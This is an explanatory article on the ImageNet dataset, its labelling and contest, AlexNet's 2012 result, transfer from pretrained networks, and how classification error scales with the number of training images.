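# Dataset size and data quality as drivers of deep-learning performance on vision benchmarks

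## What is ImageNet, and how are vision models scored on it?

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, each labelled with the name of an object in it. Computer vision researchers use it to train programs to recognise objects and to measure how well they do it. A team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li released the first version in 2009, and from 2010 to 2017 the project ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 kinds of object. A neural network won the 2012 contest by a wide margin, and image recognition has improved greatly since. Researchers can study fairly closely how much of the improvement came from more and better pictures and how much from faster computers and better programs, because so many of them have reported scores on the same photographs.

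Those scores measure image classification, in which a program must name the object in a photograph, choosing from a fixed list of classes such as "goldfish", "teapot" or "Siberian husky". The programs that do this best are neural networks, and Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains how they learn. A network takes in a number for the intensity of each pixel and passes these numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit computes its output from a weighted average of its inputs, and the last layer gives one probability per class. The weights are the model's adjustable parameters, often many millions of them, and they start out random. During training, the network processes labelled examples in batches. After each batch, a procedure called backpropagation works from the last layer to the first, finding which way to nudge each weight to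 raise the probability of the right class. One pass through all the training images is an epoch, and training usually takes dozens or hundreds of epochs.

A network with millions of weights can come close to memorising its training images, so researchers score it on images they have kept aside. They use its accuracy on those images to estimate its accuracy on any images of the same sort. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) put the margin of error at no more than about one percentage point either way for 10,000 test images. On the 50,000 images used for most ImageNet scores, the best model they tested got 82.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 82.5% to 83.2%. A difference of 0.1 percentage points between two models is well within that range.

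### How Li's team built the collection

Li had already built a smaller dataset, Caltech 101, as a doctoral student. It held about 9,000 images in 101 categories, and she spent a few months checking the candidate pictures from Google's image search herself. Researchers commonly trained on only 15 to 30 of its images per class. Li found that her own algorithms did better with it, and other groups began comparing their programs on it. It thus became a benchmark, a shared test for ranking methods. Its pictures were rather uniform, though, with most objects facing the same way and little clutter behind them.

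When she moved to Princeton in 2007, Li wanted ImageNet to cover roughly every kind of object that people recognise. The vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated that there were 30,000. She took the class names from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into entries called synsets and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that "husky" sits under "working dog", which sits under "dog". After she dropped verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth", about 22,000 entries remained.

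*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team collected photographs from the web by sending each entry's synonyms to several image search engines. Because the engines returned only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, the team added words from the parent entry (for "whippet" they also searched "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only around one result in ten showed the right thing, so they collected more than 10,000 candidates per entry on average to end up with 500 to 1,000 good pictures of each.

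Li planned to hire Princeton undergraduates to check the candidate images, until she and her student Jia Deng worked out that the job would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut the time to two years. Each worker saw a set of images with the class's WordNet definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, with more votes for harder classes. To set the number of votes, the team first had at least ten people vote on a sample of images from each class, then calculated the probability that an image showed the object given its votes. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that an image showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so images of Burmese cats needed more votes.

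Independent checkers agreed with 99.7% of the labels in 80 sampled classes. Later re-examinations of the contest images found many more faults than that figure would suggest, partly because of the question the workers had been asked. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that workers only confirmed or rejected a label that the search had proposed, without being offered alternatives. A photograph of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse could pass the check for any of those classes, and it got the label of whichever search had found it.

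Deng and colleagues launched ImageNet with 3.2 million images in 5,247 classes and hoped to reach about 50 million images. It stopped growing at 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes, or about 650 per class. Researchers often call this full collection ImageNet-21k.

### The contest and its 1,000 classes

According to the ImageNet team, they started the project because the field lacked a good common benchmark for naming objects and enough data for learning methods to generalise. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge provided the benchmark. Its organisers modelled it on PASCAL VOC, an older yearly competition with only 20 classes.

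*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the contest dataset. They picked 1,000 classes so that none was an ancestor of another in WordNet, which kept "dog" and "husky" from both being correct answers. The list changed in the first years, and in 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. They have not changed the list since, and people now call the 2012 version ImageNet-1k.

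ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167 training images, taken directly from the larger ImageNet collection. The organisers gathered another 150,000 photographs by the same method, up to three years after the training images. They split these at random into a validation set of 50,000 (50 per class) and a test set of 100,000.

| Dataset | Classes | Labelled images | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
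| Caltech 101 | 101 | about 9,000 | commonly 15–30 |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 1,431,167 | 732–1,300 |
| Full ImageNet | 21,841 | 14,197,122 | about 650 on average, no official split |

The ImageNet-1k training set alone is about 140 times the size of Caltech 101 and has at least 24 times as many examples of a typical class.

Contestants received the training and validation images with labels and the test images without them. They ran their programs on the test images and uploaded their predictions, which the organisers scored. Russakovsky and colleagues considered publishing the test labels so that teams could grade themselves, but decided this would make it too easy to fit a program to the answers. Between contests, a server kept scoring submissions but allowed each team only two per week, to limit this kind of fitting. In May 2015 the organisers announced that one group had bypassed the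 limit by opening several accounts (ImageNet, 2015).

The ImageNet (2017) rules for the final contest also separated entries that used only the contest's data from entries that used outside images or annotations. This helps show what data contributed, because teams in the first track could not improve their results by collecting more photographs.

Over the contest's life, the winning error fell from 28.2% to 2.25%, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). In July 2017 the organisers handed the competition over to Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. The server for the hidden test labels is still available, with the same weekly limit, but few papers rely on it. Papers usually report accuracy on the validation set, whose labels anyone can download.

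Researchers were already testing models on the validation set before the contest ended. The experiments in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which describes one of that year's strongest entries, mostly used the validation set as the test set. Recht and colleagues found in 2019 that most papers had used it for both developing and testing their models. After the contest ended, researchers had little reason to return to the hidden test labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that top-1 accuracy on the validation set is still the most widely reported number in visual recognition.

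A validation set is meant for choosing between versions of a model during development. Researchers who pick the version with the best validation score, and then report that same score, have tuned the model on the data used to test it. They can avoid this by setting aside part of the training data for tuning, though they are not required to. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) held out 50,000 training images for development and kept the official validation set for the final test.

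### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

Each ImageNet-1k image has exactly one official label, even when it shows several objects. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a strawberry and an apple that is labelled only "strawberry". A program has no way to determine which of the two the official label names. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted the answer as right if any guess matched the label.

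Suppose a model's guesses for that photograph, from most to least confident, are apple, strawberry, pomegranate, fig and lemon. The model is wrong under top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, but right under top-5 accuracy, which counts all five. If its first guess matches the label on seven of ten images, and one of its next four guesses matches on two more, its top-1 accuracy is 70% and its top-5 accuracy is 90%.

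The organisers also tried a third measure, which penalised mistaking one dog breed for another less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the contestants in the same order, so from 2012 they kept only top-5, the simplest. Research papers have since switched to top-1, probably because top-5 scores approached 100% first. The best model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 96% on top-5 and 83% on top-1.

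Many papers report error instead, which is 100% minus accuracy. Error makes it easier to see how much progress a gain represents when accuracy is already high. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% halves the error, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%.

### The models and how people train them

Four families of model are common in this field. Convolutional networks slide small pattern detectors across the image, so a detector that has learned to respond to an edge or an eye works anywhere in it. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was one. ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, which made it practical to train networks more than a hundred layers deep. A ResNet won the contest in 2015. Vision transformers cut the image into small square patches and learn which patches to relate to each other, with much less built-in knowledge of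 how pictures are laid out than convolutional networks have. Image-text models learn from captioned photographs to give a picture and its description similar numerical representations. OpenAI's CLIP is the best known.

Data augmentation gets more out of a fixed set of photographs by randomly altering the training images each time they are used, while keeping their labels. The standard method for ImageNet crops a random rectangle, covering 5% to 100% of the picture's area by default, and rescales it to the model's input size. Other methods shift the colours or blend two images together. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, trained 522 small vision transformers on ImageNet-1k to find the best cropping settings. With the most common implementation, the gentlest cropping in the comparison worked best for models trained for 30 epochs, giving 69.7% top-1 accuracy, and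 the harshest worked best for models trained for 300 epochs, giving 79.8%. The ten-point gain required no new photographs and came mostly from the longer training. ImageNet scores from different papers should therefore be compared with care, even when the models saw the same data.

Other ImageNet-1k scores come from models trained on far more data than ImageNet-1k contains. Researchers first pretrain a model on a large dataset, such as the full ImageNet. They then fine-tune it, continuing the training briefly on the dataset they care about, usually after replacing the last layer with one that has the right number of classes. What the model learned about shapes and textures carries over, so fine-tuning needs fewer examples. The result is still called an "ImageNet-1k accuracy", and the number of images used can only be found in the description of the training.

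Image-text models can skip the second stage. In zero-shot classification, a researcher gives the model the 1,000 class names as text, and the model assigns each photograph to the name with the closest representation, without training on labelled ImageNet examples. The result then depends on how well the names describe the classes. Kisel and colleagues note that ImageNet-1k has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, and a model given only the word cannot tell the two classes apart.

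## What did ImageNet contribute to the 2012 breakthrough?

When Li began work on ImageNet in 2007, few of her colleagues thought computer vision needed it. Most researchers were trying to design better algorithms, which they tested on small collections of pictures. One mentor told Li she had taken the idea "way too far", as Understanding AI reports from her memoir. She won none of the federal grants she applied for. Deng later recalled sceptics asking why anyone would attempt thousands of kinds of object when programs could not handle even one well. Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* credits one senior professor, the computer architecture expert Kai Li, with championing the project when few others did. The conference that published the ImageNet paper in 2009 gave the team a poster but no talk.

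The sceptics also doubted that the algorithms of the time could make use of so many images. The first two contests seemed to prove them right.

### Two years of small gains, then AlexNet

Eleven teams entered in 2010 and only four in 2011. Both winners used support vector machines, a standard method that draws boundaries between classes. The best entries of the first three years had these scores:

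| Year | Team | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2010 | Xerox | hand-designed features | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox | hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2011 | University of Amsterdam | hand-designed features | 31.0% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto, with extra images | neural network | 15.3% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto, contest images only | neural network | 16.4% |
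| 2012 | University of Tokyo | hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2012 | University of Oxford | hand-designed features | 27.0% |

The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and Li started to wonder whether the critics had been right. In 2012 the best entry using the older methods did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, though the organisers had made the task harder by adding dog breeds.

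The Toronto team consisted of two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks since the 1970s. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a historian's account for the Computer History Museum, Sutskever expected neural networks to keep improving with more data and persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. Hinton had also been looking for a way to convince vision researchers. When one of them, Jitendra Malik, suggested the PASCAL VOC contest, Hinton objected that its dataset was too small, and Malik pointed him to ImageNet.

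People usually quote AlexNet's error as 15.3%, but the team reached that figure with images from outside the contest. The 16.4% they got from the contest images alone is a fairer comparison with Tokyo's runner-up score of 26.2%. The gap of almost ten points is too large to be luck, since Russakovsky and colleagues put the 99.9% confidence interval at less than half a point either side of each score. In the ImageNet team's analysis of the 2012 contest, AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all categories, so the gap did not come from a few easy classes.

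The organisers changed some classes each year, so the 2010 and 2012 scores are not strictly comparable. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by also training a network on the 2010 data, whose test labels were public. Its top-5 error was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best previously published result.

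### What AlexNet did differently

The older systems worked in two stages. The Oxford team's 2012 entry, described on that year's ImageNet results page, is typical. A fixed program first computed descriptions of small patches all over the image, some recording the directions of edges and others recording colour. It then condensed each kind of description into about 135,000 numbers and joined them into one list of about 270,000 per image. In the second stage, the team trained one support vector machine per class on these lists, so the labels influenced only this stage. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* explains that researchers improved the features by designing better ones by hand rather than through training.

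AlexNet learned both stages together from the raw pixels. Its five convolutional layers and three ordinary ("fully connected") layers had 60 million parameters. The basic design was old. Yann LeCun had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits around 1990, and his 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, a thousandth as many as AlexNet.

The Toronto team's additions included a simpler function for computing each unit's output, which let a small test network learn about six times faster, and dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that units cannot rely too heavily on one another. The team trained on two Nvidia gaming cards for five to six days, passing over the images about 90 times. Another group working on similar networks found that their graphics-card code ran about 60 times as fast as the same calculation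 on an ordinary processor. At that ratio, one training run of AlexNet on an ordinary processor would have taken ten months to a year, about as long as Krizhevsky spent repeatedly adjusting and retraining the network.

The AlexNet paper gives some idea of what each ingredient was worth:

- **Depth.** Removing any one of the middle layers raised top-1 error by about two points. Each convolutional layer held no more than about 1% of the parameters, so the loss had little to do with the network's total size.
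- **Averaging.** A single network had a top-5 error of 18.2% on the validation set. Averaging the predictions of five networks brought it down to 16.4%. Most of the lead over the runner-up was there before averaging, and the Tokyo team also combined several classifiers.
- **Data augmentation.** The team cut random squares of 224 by 224 pixels out of images of 256 by 256 and mirrored half of them. By their count this multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies were very similar to each other. Without it, the network overfitted so badly that they would have had to use a much smaller one. Random shifts in colour took off another point of top-1 error.
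- **Extra images.** The team pretrained a network on the whole ImageNet collection, about 15 million images, and fine-tuned it on the contest images. Its top-5 error on the validation set was 16.6%, against 18.2% for the single network above. Two such networks, averaged with the original five, gave the 15.3%.

The last comparison is the paper's closest measure of the value of data, but the pretrained network also had an extra convolutional layer, which may account for some of the 1.6 points. Even if all of the gain came from the images, twelve times as much data helped far less than the switch from hand-designed features to a neural network.

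### Was data the missing piece?

The argument for data starts from how little the networks had changed, since LeCun had the architecture and training method two decades earlier. Understanding AI argues that he could not have trained anything like AlexNet in the early 1990s because no chip was fast enough, and that even with a big enough computer he would have lacked the images. Collecting a million labelled photographs before web search and online labour markets would have been hugely expensive.

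Krizhevsky and colleagues point out that a label picking one class out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information. The 1.2 million labels of ImageNet-1k therefore carry about 12 million bits, while AlexNet had 60 million parameters. The team found that this was not enough to prevent considerable overfitting, so they needed augmentation and dropout. The labels of Caltech 101, Li's earlier dataset, carry only about 60,000 bits.

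In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University trained a close relative of AlexNet on Caltech 101 alone, with 30 images per class. It classified 46.5% of the test images correctly, while the best earlier method got about 84%. They then took the same network trained on ImageNet, with the few images that appeared in both datasets removed, and trained only a new last layer on the same Caltech images. Accuracy rose to 86.5%. So on Caltech 101, one of the field's benchmarks before ImageNet, a big neural network trained from scratch was a poor choice, and researchers who worked with datasets of that size had good reason to ignore it.

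Every team in the contest had ImageNet, so the dataset alone does not explain the 2012 breakthrough. That year, the four best teams using hand-designed features trained on the same 1.2 million images as the winner and had errors between 26.2% and 29.6%. The 2010 winner also had a large dataset but did not make the breakthrough. After researchers switched to neural networks, the winning error on the unchanged dataset fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 6.7% in 2014.

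This reply shows that the images alone were not sufficient. It doesn't show that they were useless to the older methods, because the contest did not test those methods with fewer images. The older systems may also have been too small for the data. Xerox, working with the French institute INRIA, entered two versions of its system in 2012. One described each image with 64,000 numbers and had an error of 33.4%. The other used about a million numbers and had an error of 27.1%. The larger version was still more than ten points behind AlexNet.

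In 2011 DanNet, a convolutional network that Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained on graphics cards, won four image recognition contests. Hsu notes that these contests used smaller datasets and that the wins did not change the direction of the field. DanNet shows that convolutional networks trained on graphics cards could already beat the competition on narrower tasks without a large dataset. ImageNet added both the training images and a hard, general test that vision researchers cared about. It's hard to say which of the two mattered more for how quickly people changed their minds.

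The 2012 result supports a fairly strong claim that a large labelled dataset was necessary, but only a weak claim that it was sufficient. A network with 60 million parameters, trained from scratch with the methods of the time, needed far more labelled images than any earlier benchmark of everyday objects offered. Training it within a few years also required graphics cards. The result does not show that 1.2 million images was the threshold, that the images had to come from ImageNet, or how much of the ten-point gain came from data. If removing either the images or the graphics cards would have lost most of the gain, their shares of the credit add up to more than 100%.

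Judging by Li's own account, luck may have played a part in ImageNet's contribution to the 2012 breakthrough. In their retrospective slides *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng (2017) describe the aim as moving the field's attention from models to data, and quote the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross's suggestion that datasets may limit AI more than algorithms do. But they list the return of neural networks under "unexpected outcomes", and Li had hardly thought about neural networks when building the dataset.

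### Reusing the features for other tasks

ImageNet's second contribution was that researchers with only a few labelled images of their own could start from a network pretrained on it. Zeiler and Fergus used such a network to beat the best published result on Caltech-256, a larger successor to Caltech 101, with just six training images per class. Training the new last layer on 30 images per class took 17 minutes.

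Object detection gained in the same way. A detector has to find every object in a picture and draw a box around each, and boxes cost much more to annotate than single labels. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. In the 2014 ImageNet detection contest, the three best entries all used the classification images as extra training data, according to the official ImageNet results. Russakovsky and colleagues report that adding these images raised the mAP of the University of Amsterdam's 2014 system from 32.0 to 35.4 and that of NEC's 2013 system from 19.6 to 20.9. These gains are useful but much smaller than those on Caltech, probably because the detection contest already had hundreds of thousands of training images of its own.

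By the mid-2010s, pretraining on ImageNet was standard in most of computer vision. Researchers disagreed about why it worked so well. Some credited the number of images, others the number of classes, and others the many similar classes, such as dog breeds, which might force a network to learn finer distinctions.

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, tested these explanations by pretraining AlexNet on altered versions of ImageNet-1k. They then fine-tuned each network on three tasks: detecting objects in PASCAL VOC photographs, recognising what people in photographs are doing, and sorting the photographs of a dataset called SUN into 397 kinds of scene. Their main results for objects and scenes were:

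| Pretraining data | Object detection (mAP) | Scene accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| 125 classes, 1,000 images each | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| 1,000 classes, 125 images each | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| 500 classes, 1,000 images each | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| 1,000 classes, 500 images each | 57.0 | 49.7 |
| All images, labels merged into 127 broad classes | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| All images and all 1,000 classes | 58.3 | 52.2 |

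The number of images mattered, with steeply diminishing returns. Pretraining on all of ImageNet raised the detection score by 17 points over the score without pretraining. Huh and colleagues took that baseline from an earlier paper. Half of the images gave 92% of the gain, and a tenth gave about 55%. The shares were lower for scene classification, about 85% and 40%. Accuracy on ImageNet itself kept rising steadily with more images, so the full dataset helped people competing on ImageNet more than people using its features for other tasks.

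For a fixed number of images, it made little difference whether they came from many classes or few. The largest gap was at 250,000 images, where the detection score was 54.8 with fewer classes and more images per class, and 52.5 with more classes and fewer images per class. That gap may be noise, since the paper elsewhere gives 54.6 for what appears to be the second setup (1,000 classes with 250 images each).

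Fine distinctions between classes mattered less than many had assumed. Huh and colleagues merged related labels by moving up the WordNet hierarchy, while keeping every image. With 486 classes instead of 1,000, detection fell by 1.7 points and scene accuracy by 0.8, while action recognition rose by 0.6. Even 127 broad classes kept most of the benefit. A network trained on those 127 also learned to separate many of the finer classes without receiving their labels. When Huh and colleagues classified images by their nearest neighbours in its representation, accuracy on the fine classes was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on them directly.

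The pretraining classes also did not have to include the objects in the target task. When Huh and colleagues removed every class that overlapped with PASCAL's 20, leaving 771, the detection score fell only from 58.3 to 57.8. Pretraining on Places, a dataset of scenes instead of objects, gave 53.8. The network evidently learned fairly general features, though the kind of photograph still made some difference.

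Their last experiment showed that more data does not always help. They split the 1,000 classes into mostly inanimate objects and mostly living things, then trained one network on a single half and another on both halves. They retrained the last layer of the second network for the half the first had seen, and the first network still did better on that half. When they split the classes at random, so that similar classes landed on both sides, the extra images helped. After longer retraining of all the layers, the inanimate half also benefited from pictures of living things, but the living half still gained nothing from the inanimate ones.

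Huh and colleagues tested only AlexNet and suggested that its limited capacity might explain why it gained so little from the second half of the images. They left open whether the results would hold for deeper networks such as ResNet, which already existed. They also suspected that PASCAL and SUN were too similar to ImageNet to be a hard test of the features.

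## How does accuracy rise with the number of training images, and can the curve be extrapolated?

Accuracy on ImageNet itself kept rising as Huh and colleagues added training images. To describe how fast it rises, researchers use a learning curve, which plots a model's error on new images against the number of images in its training set. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as the average error over many random training sets of the same size, because any single set may give an unusually high or low error. Deep networks take a lot of computation to train, so researchers often train only one or a few per size. Many people also use "learning curve" for a different plot, which shows the error over the course of one training run.

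For deep networks, the usual description of the curve is a power law:

error = a · n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training images, and a sets the overall height of the curve. The exponent b sets how steeply the error falls, and c is the irreducible error, which remains however many images researchers add. If c is zero, each doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b), and the curve is a straight line with slope −b on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes.

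### What Hestness and colleagues measured

Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image classification in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). For images, they trained ResNets on random subsets of ImageNet-1k, from one image per class to 800 (62% of the training set).

A network that suits 800,000 images is rarely the best choice for 10,000, so the team searched for the best model size again for each amount of data. They varied the width of the networks and their depth, from 10 to 200 layers, which gave between 89,000 and 121 million parameters. Each point on their curve therefore shows the best ResNet they found for that amount. The best model size grew by only about 49% each time the number of images doubled.

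Hestness and colleagues divide a learning curve into three regions:

- **Near guessing.** With fewer than about 25 images per class, their ResNets did little better than random guessing, which is wrong 99.9% of the time when there are 1,000 classes.
- **Steady improvement.** With more images, the error fell along a power law.
- **Irreducible error.** Eventually the curve should flatten. Some test images have wrong labels, and others do not contain enough information to settle the answer, like the photograph of a strawberry and an apple. The team reached this region only in toy problems.

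The ImageNet boundary at 25 images per class can depend on how well the network is tuned. The team warns that a badly tuned network can stay at chance accuracy even with enough data to do better.

In the region of steady improvement, the exponent was 0.309 for top-1 error, 0.488 for top-5 error, and 0.350 for cross-entropy, the training loss. The rate of improvement thus depends on the measure as well as on the images, and top-5 error falls proportionally faster than top-1 error as data is added. The ImageNet measurements above guessing level span only about five doublings, from 25 to 800 images per class.

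### What the exponent means in images

With an exponent of 0.309, doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.309), or 0.807, a cut of about 19%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.309), or about 9.4 times as many images. For top-5 error, doubling the data cuts the error by about 29%, and halving it takes about 4.1 times as many images.

Suppose a model has a top-1 error of 30% after training on a million images. The table shows what happens to it at this exponent, first with no irreducible error and then with an irreducible error of 5%:

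| Training images | Top-1 error, c = 0 | Top-1 error, c = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 million | 24.2% | 25.2% |
| 4 million | 19.5% | 21.3% |
| 8 million | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| 16 million | 12.7% | 15.6% |

With no irreducible error, the first extra million images raise accuracy by 5.8 points. The last doubling adds eight million images but raises accuracy by only 3.0 points. Under a power law, more data therefore always helps, but each additional point of accuracy requires more images than the one before.

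Irreducible error also increases the number of images needed, because more images reduce only the part of the error above it. To reach 15% error, the model in the example needs 9.4 million images if the irreducible error c is zero and about 19 million if c is 5%. The two curves differ by only one percentage point at two million images, so measurements at small sizes are little help in telling which is right.

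### Do better models make the curve steeper?

Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures and training methods lowered the whole curve without changing its slope. If this is true in general, a given improvement in the model lowers error as much as multiplying the dataset by a fixed factor. At an exponent of 0.309, an architecture that cuts the error by 10% at every dataset size gives the same gain as about 40% more images. Researchers could also save computation by comparing designs on small datasets, because the ranking would not change as the data grew.

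The evidence for this finding comes from language and speech. Two rather different models for predicting the next word had exponents of 0.066 and 0.070, and two speech recognisers had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296. For images the team tested only ResNets, so their experiments do not show whether other designs, such as vision transformers, have equally steep learning curves.

The shape of the learning curve seems to depend partly on the model. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) found that widening a network made the curve steeper, up to a point, while depth mattered less. Viering and Loog also collect many examples from older methods in which one learning curve crosses another. In one comparison, the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression, the simpler method, doing better on little data and decision trees, the more flexible one, doing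 better on more.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, trained vision transformers of 2.5 to 38 million parameters with and without distillation, in which a smaller trained model guides the training of a larger one. Distillation lowered the error when the pretraining dataset was small and raised it when the dataset was large. A researcher who compared the two training methods only on small datasets would have picked the one that does worse on large datasets.

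### Why would the error follow a power law?

Classical theory predicts power laws with larger exponents than those measured on real tasks. For example, the typical error in estimating how often a weighted coin lands heads falls with the square root of the number of tosses, which is an exponent of 0.5. Other classical results give an exponent of 1. Hestness and colleagues mostly found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 on real tasks and had no explanation for them.

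Bahri and colleagues, at Google and Johns Hopkins University, derive small exponents from the geometry of the data. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, but almost any random choice of those numbers looks like static. Real photographs differ in far fewer independent ways, such as the pose of the object or the direction of the light. The number of these ways is the intrinsic dimension of the data, d.

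1. As the training set grows, a new image will on average have a closer neighbour in it. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a flat sheet and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The distance therefore shrinks as n^(−1/d).
2. Assume that the model fits all its training images exactly, and that both the right answer and the model's answer change smoothly from one image to the next. The two answers agree at the neighbour, so they cannot have drifted far apart at the new image. The error is then at most a constant times n^(−1/d).
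3. This is an upper limit, and the error usually falls faster. If the model in effect draws straight lines between neighbouring training points, it misses by roughly the square of the distance between them. A squared-error measure squares that again. The error then shrinks as the fourth power of the distance, which gives an exponent of 4/d.

Data with many dimensions have small exponents because new examples have more space to fill. Taken literally, the cross-entropy exponent of 0.350 would imply that ImageNet has an intrinsic dimension of about 11.

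That number deserves little trust, because Bahri and colleagues found the 4/d relationship "less clear" on standard image datasets. The rule closely predicted the measured exponents in their artificial tests, where they chose the dimension of the inputs and trained networks to imitate another network that generated the labels.

Two of their other experiments support the idea that the exponent depends more on the pictures than on the labels. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 tiny training photographs, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. Merging the CIFAR-100 classes into broader groups changed the error but had no visible effect on the exponent, which fits with Huh and colleagues' experiments on merged ImageNet classes. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures changed the exponent strongly.

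The argument assumes a model much larger than its dataset. If the model is small and the number of images, n, far exceeds its number of parameters, the error approaches the lowest that this model can reach, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/n. Bahri and colleagues found this exponent of 1 for several architectures and datasets, using networks with only about 1,000 parameters. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) analyzes simpler linear models and shows that both kinds of scaling are present at once. Whichever of data and model size is scarcer has an exponent that depends on the dataset and model, and the other has an exponent of 1. A learning curve for a fixed network can therefore differ greatly from one for networks that grow with the data, as those of Hestness and colleagues did.

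Researchers have not settled on this account. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts at least three distinct explanations for power laws when data or model size is the bottleneck. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how the theories apply to practical settings such as language models. For now, researchers have to measure the exponent for each task.

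### Predicting accuracy on larger datasets

Learning curves are useful for predicting how much accuracy would improve with more data before paying for that data. The simplest test is to set aside most of a dataset, fit a curve to the results from training on the smaller part, and compare its predictions with the accuracy reached when the held-out data is added.

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019) predicts error from dataset size and model size together. Its formula adds a term that shrinks as a power of the number of images, a term that shrinks as a power of the number of parameters, and a constant for the irreducible error. This sum is then passed through a function that levels off at the error of random guessing when either the dataset or the model is very small. For image classification, the formula has five numbers to fit.

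The ImageNet experiments used ResNet-50 models of different widths, trained on different fractions of the data with the same settings. The formula was fitted to runs with at most an eighth of the images and a sixteenth of the parameters, then used to predict the error of all the larger runs. The predictions differed from the measured error by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. These are relative figures, so for a model with a true error of 25% the typical miss would be about one percentage point, which is good for an extrapolation to eight times the data. The method failed when most of the small runs did little better than guessing, or when there were fewer runs than constants to fit.

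Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, a study from Nvidia, had much less success with curves in data size alone. They compared the power law with three other formulas that also rise and flatten: a logarithm, an algebraic root and an arctangent, which levels off quickly towards a ceiling. They fitted each formula to ResNet results on 10%, 20% or 50% of ImageNet and extrapolated to the full dataset. The table gives the typical miss, in percentage points of accuracy:

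| Formula | Fitted on 10% | Fitted on 20% | Fitted on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 23.9 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Logarithm | 17.2 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Algebraic root | 60.1 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Arctangent | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

A forecast that misses by 24 points is useless. Rosenfeld and colleagues started from a similar share of the images and did far better, probably because they had more data to fit. Lucas and colleagues fitted the 10% curves to only four training runs, the smallest with about 30 images per class, where accuracy is close to guessing level. Rosenfeld and colleagues also used runs with many model sizes, and their formula accounts for accuracy near guessing level, but their method requires more training runs.

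Lucas and colleagues mainly studied the reverse problem of estimating how many images a team must collect to reach a given accuracy. This is harder because the curve is so flat that a small error in accuracy becomes a large error in the number of images. Their ResNet needed about 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy on ImageNet. Curves fitted on 600,000 images mispredicted the accuracy at 900,000 by 1 to 6 percentage points, and their estimates of the images required were off by 120,000 to 310,000. The problem grows as models improve. With an exponent of 0.309 and no irreducible error, one more point of accuracy requires about 10% more images when the error is 33%, and about 40% more when the error is 10%.

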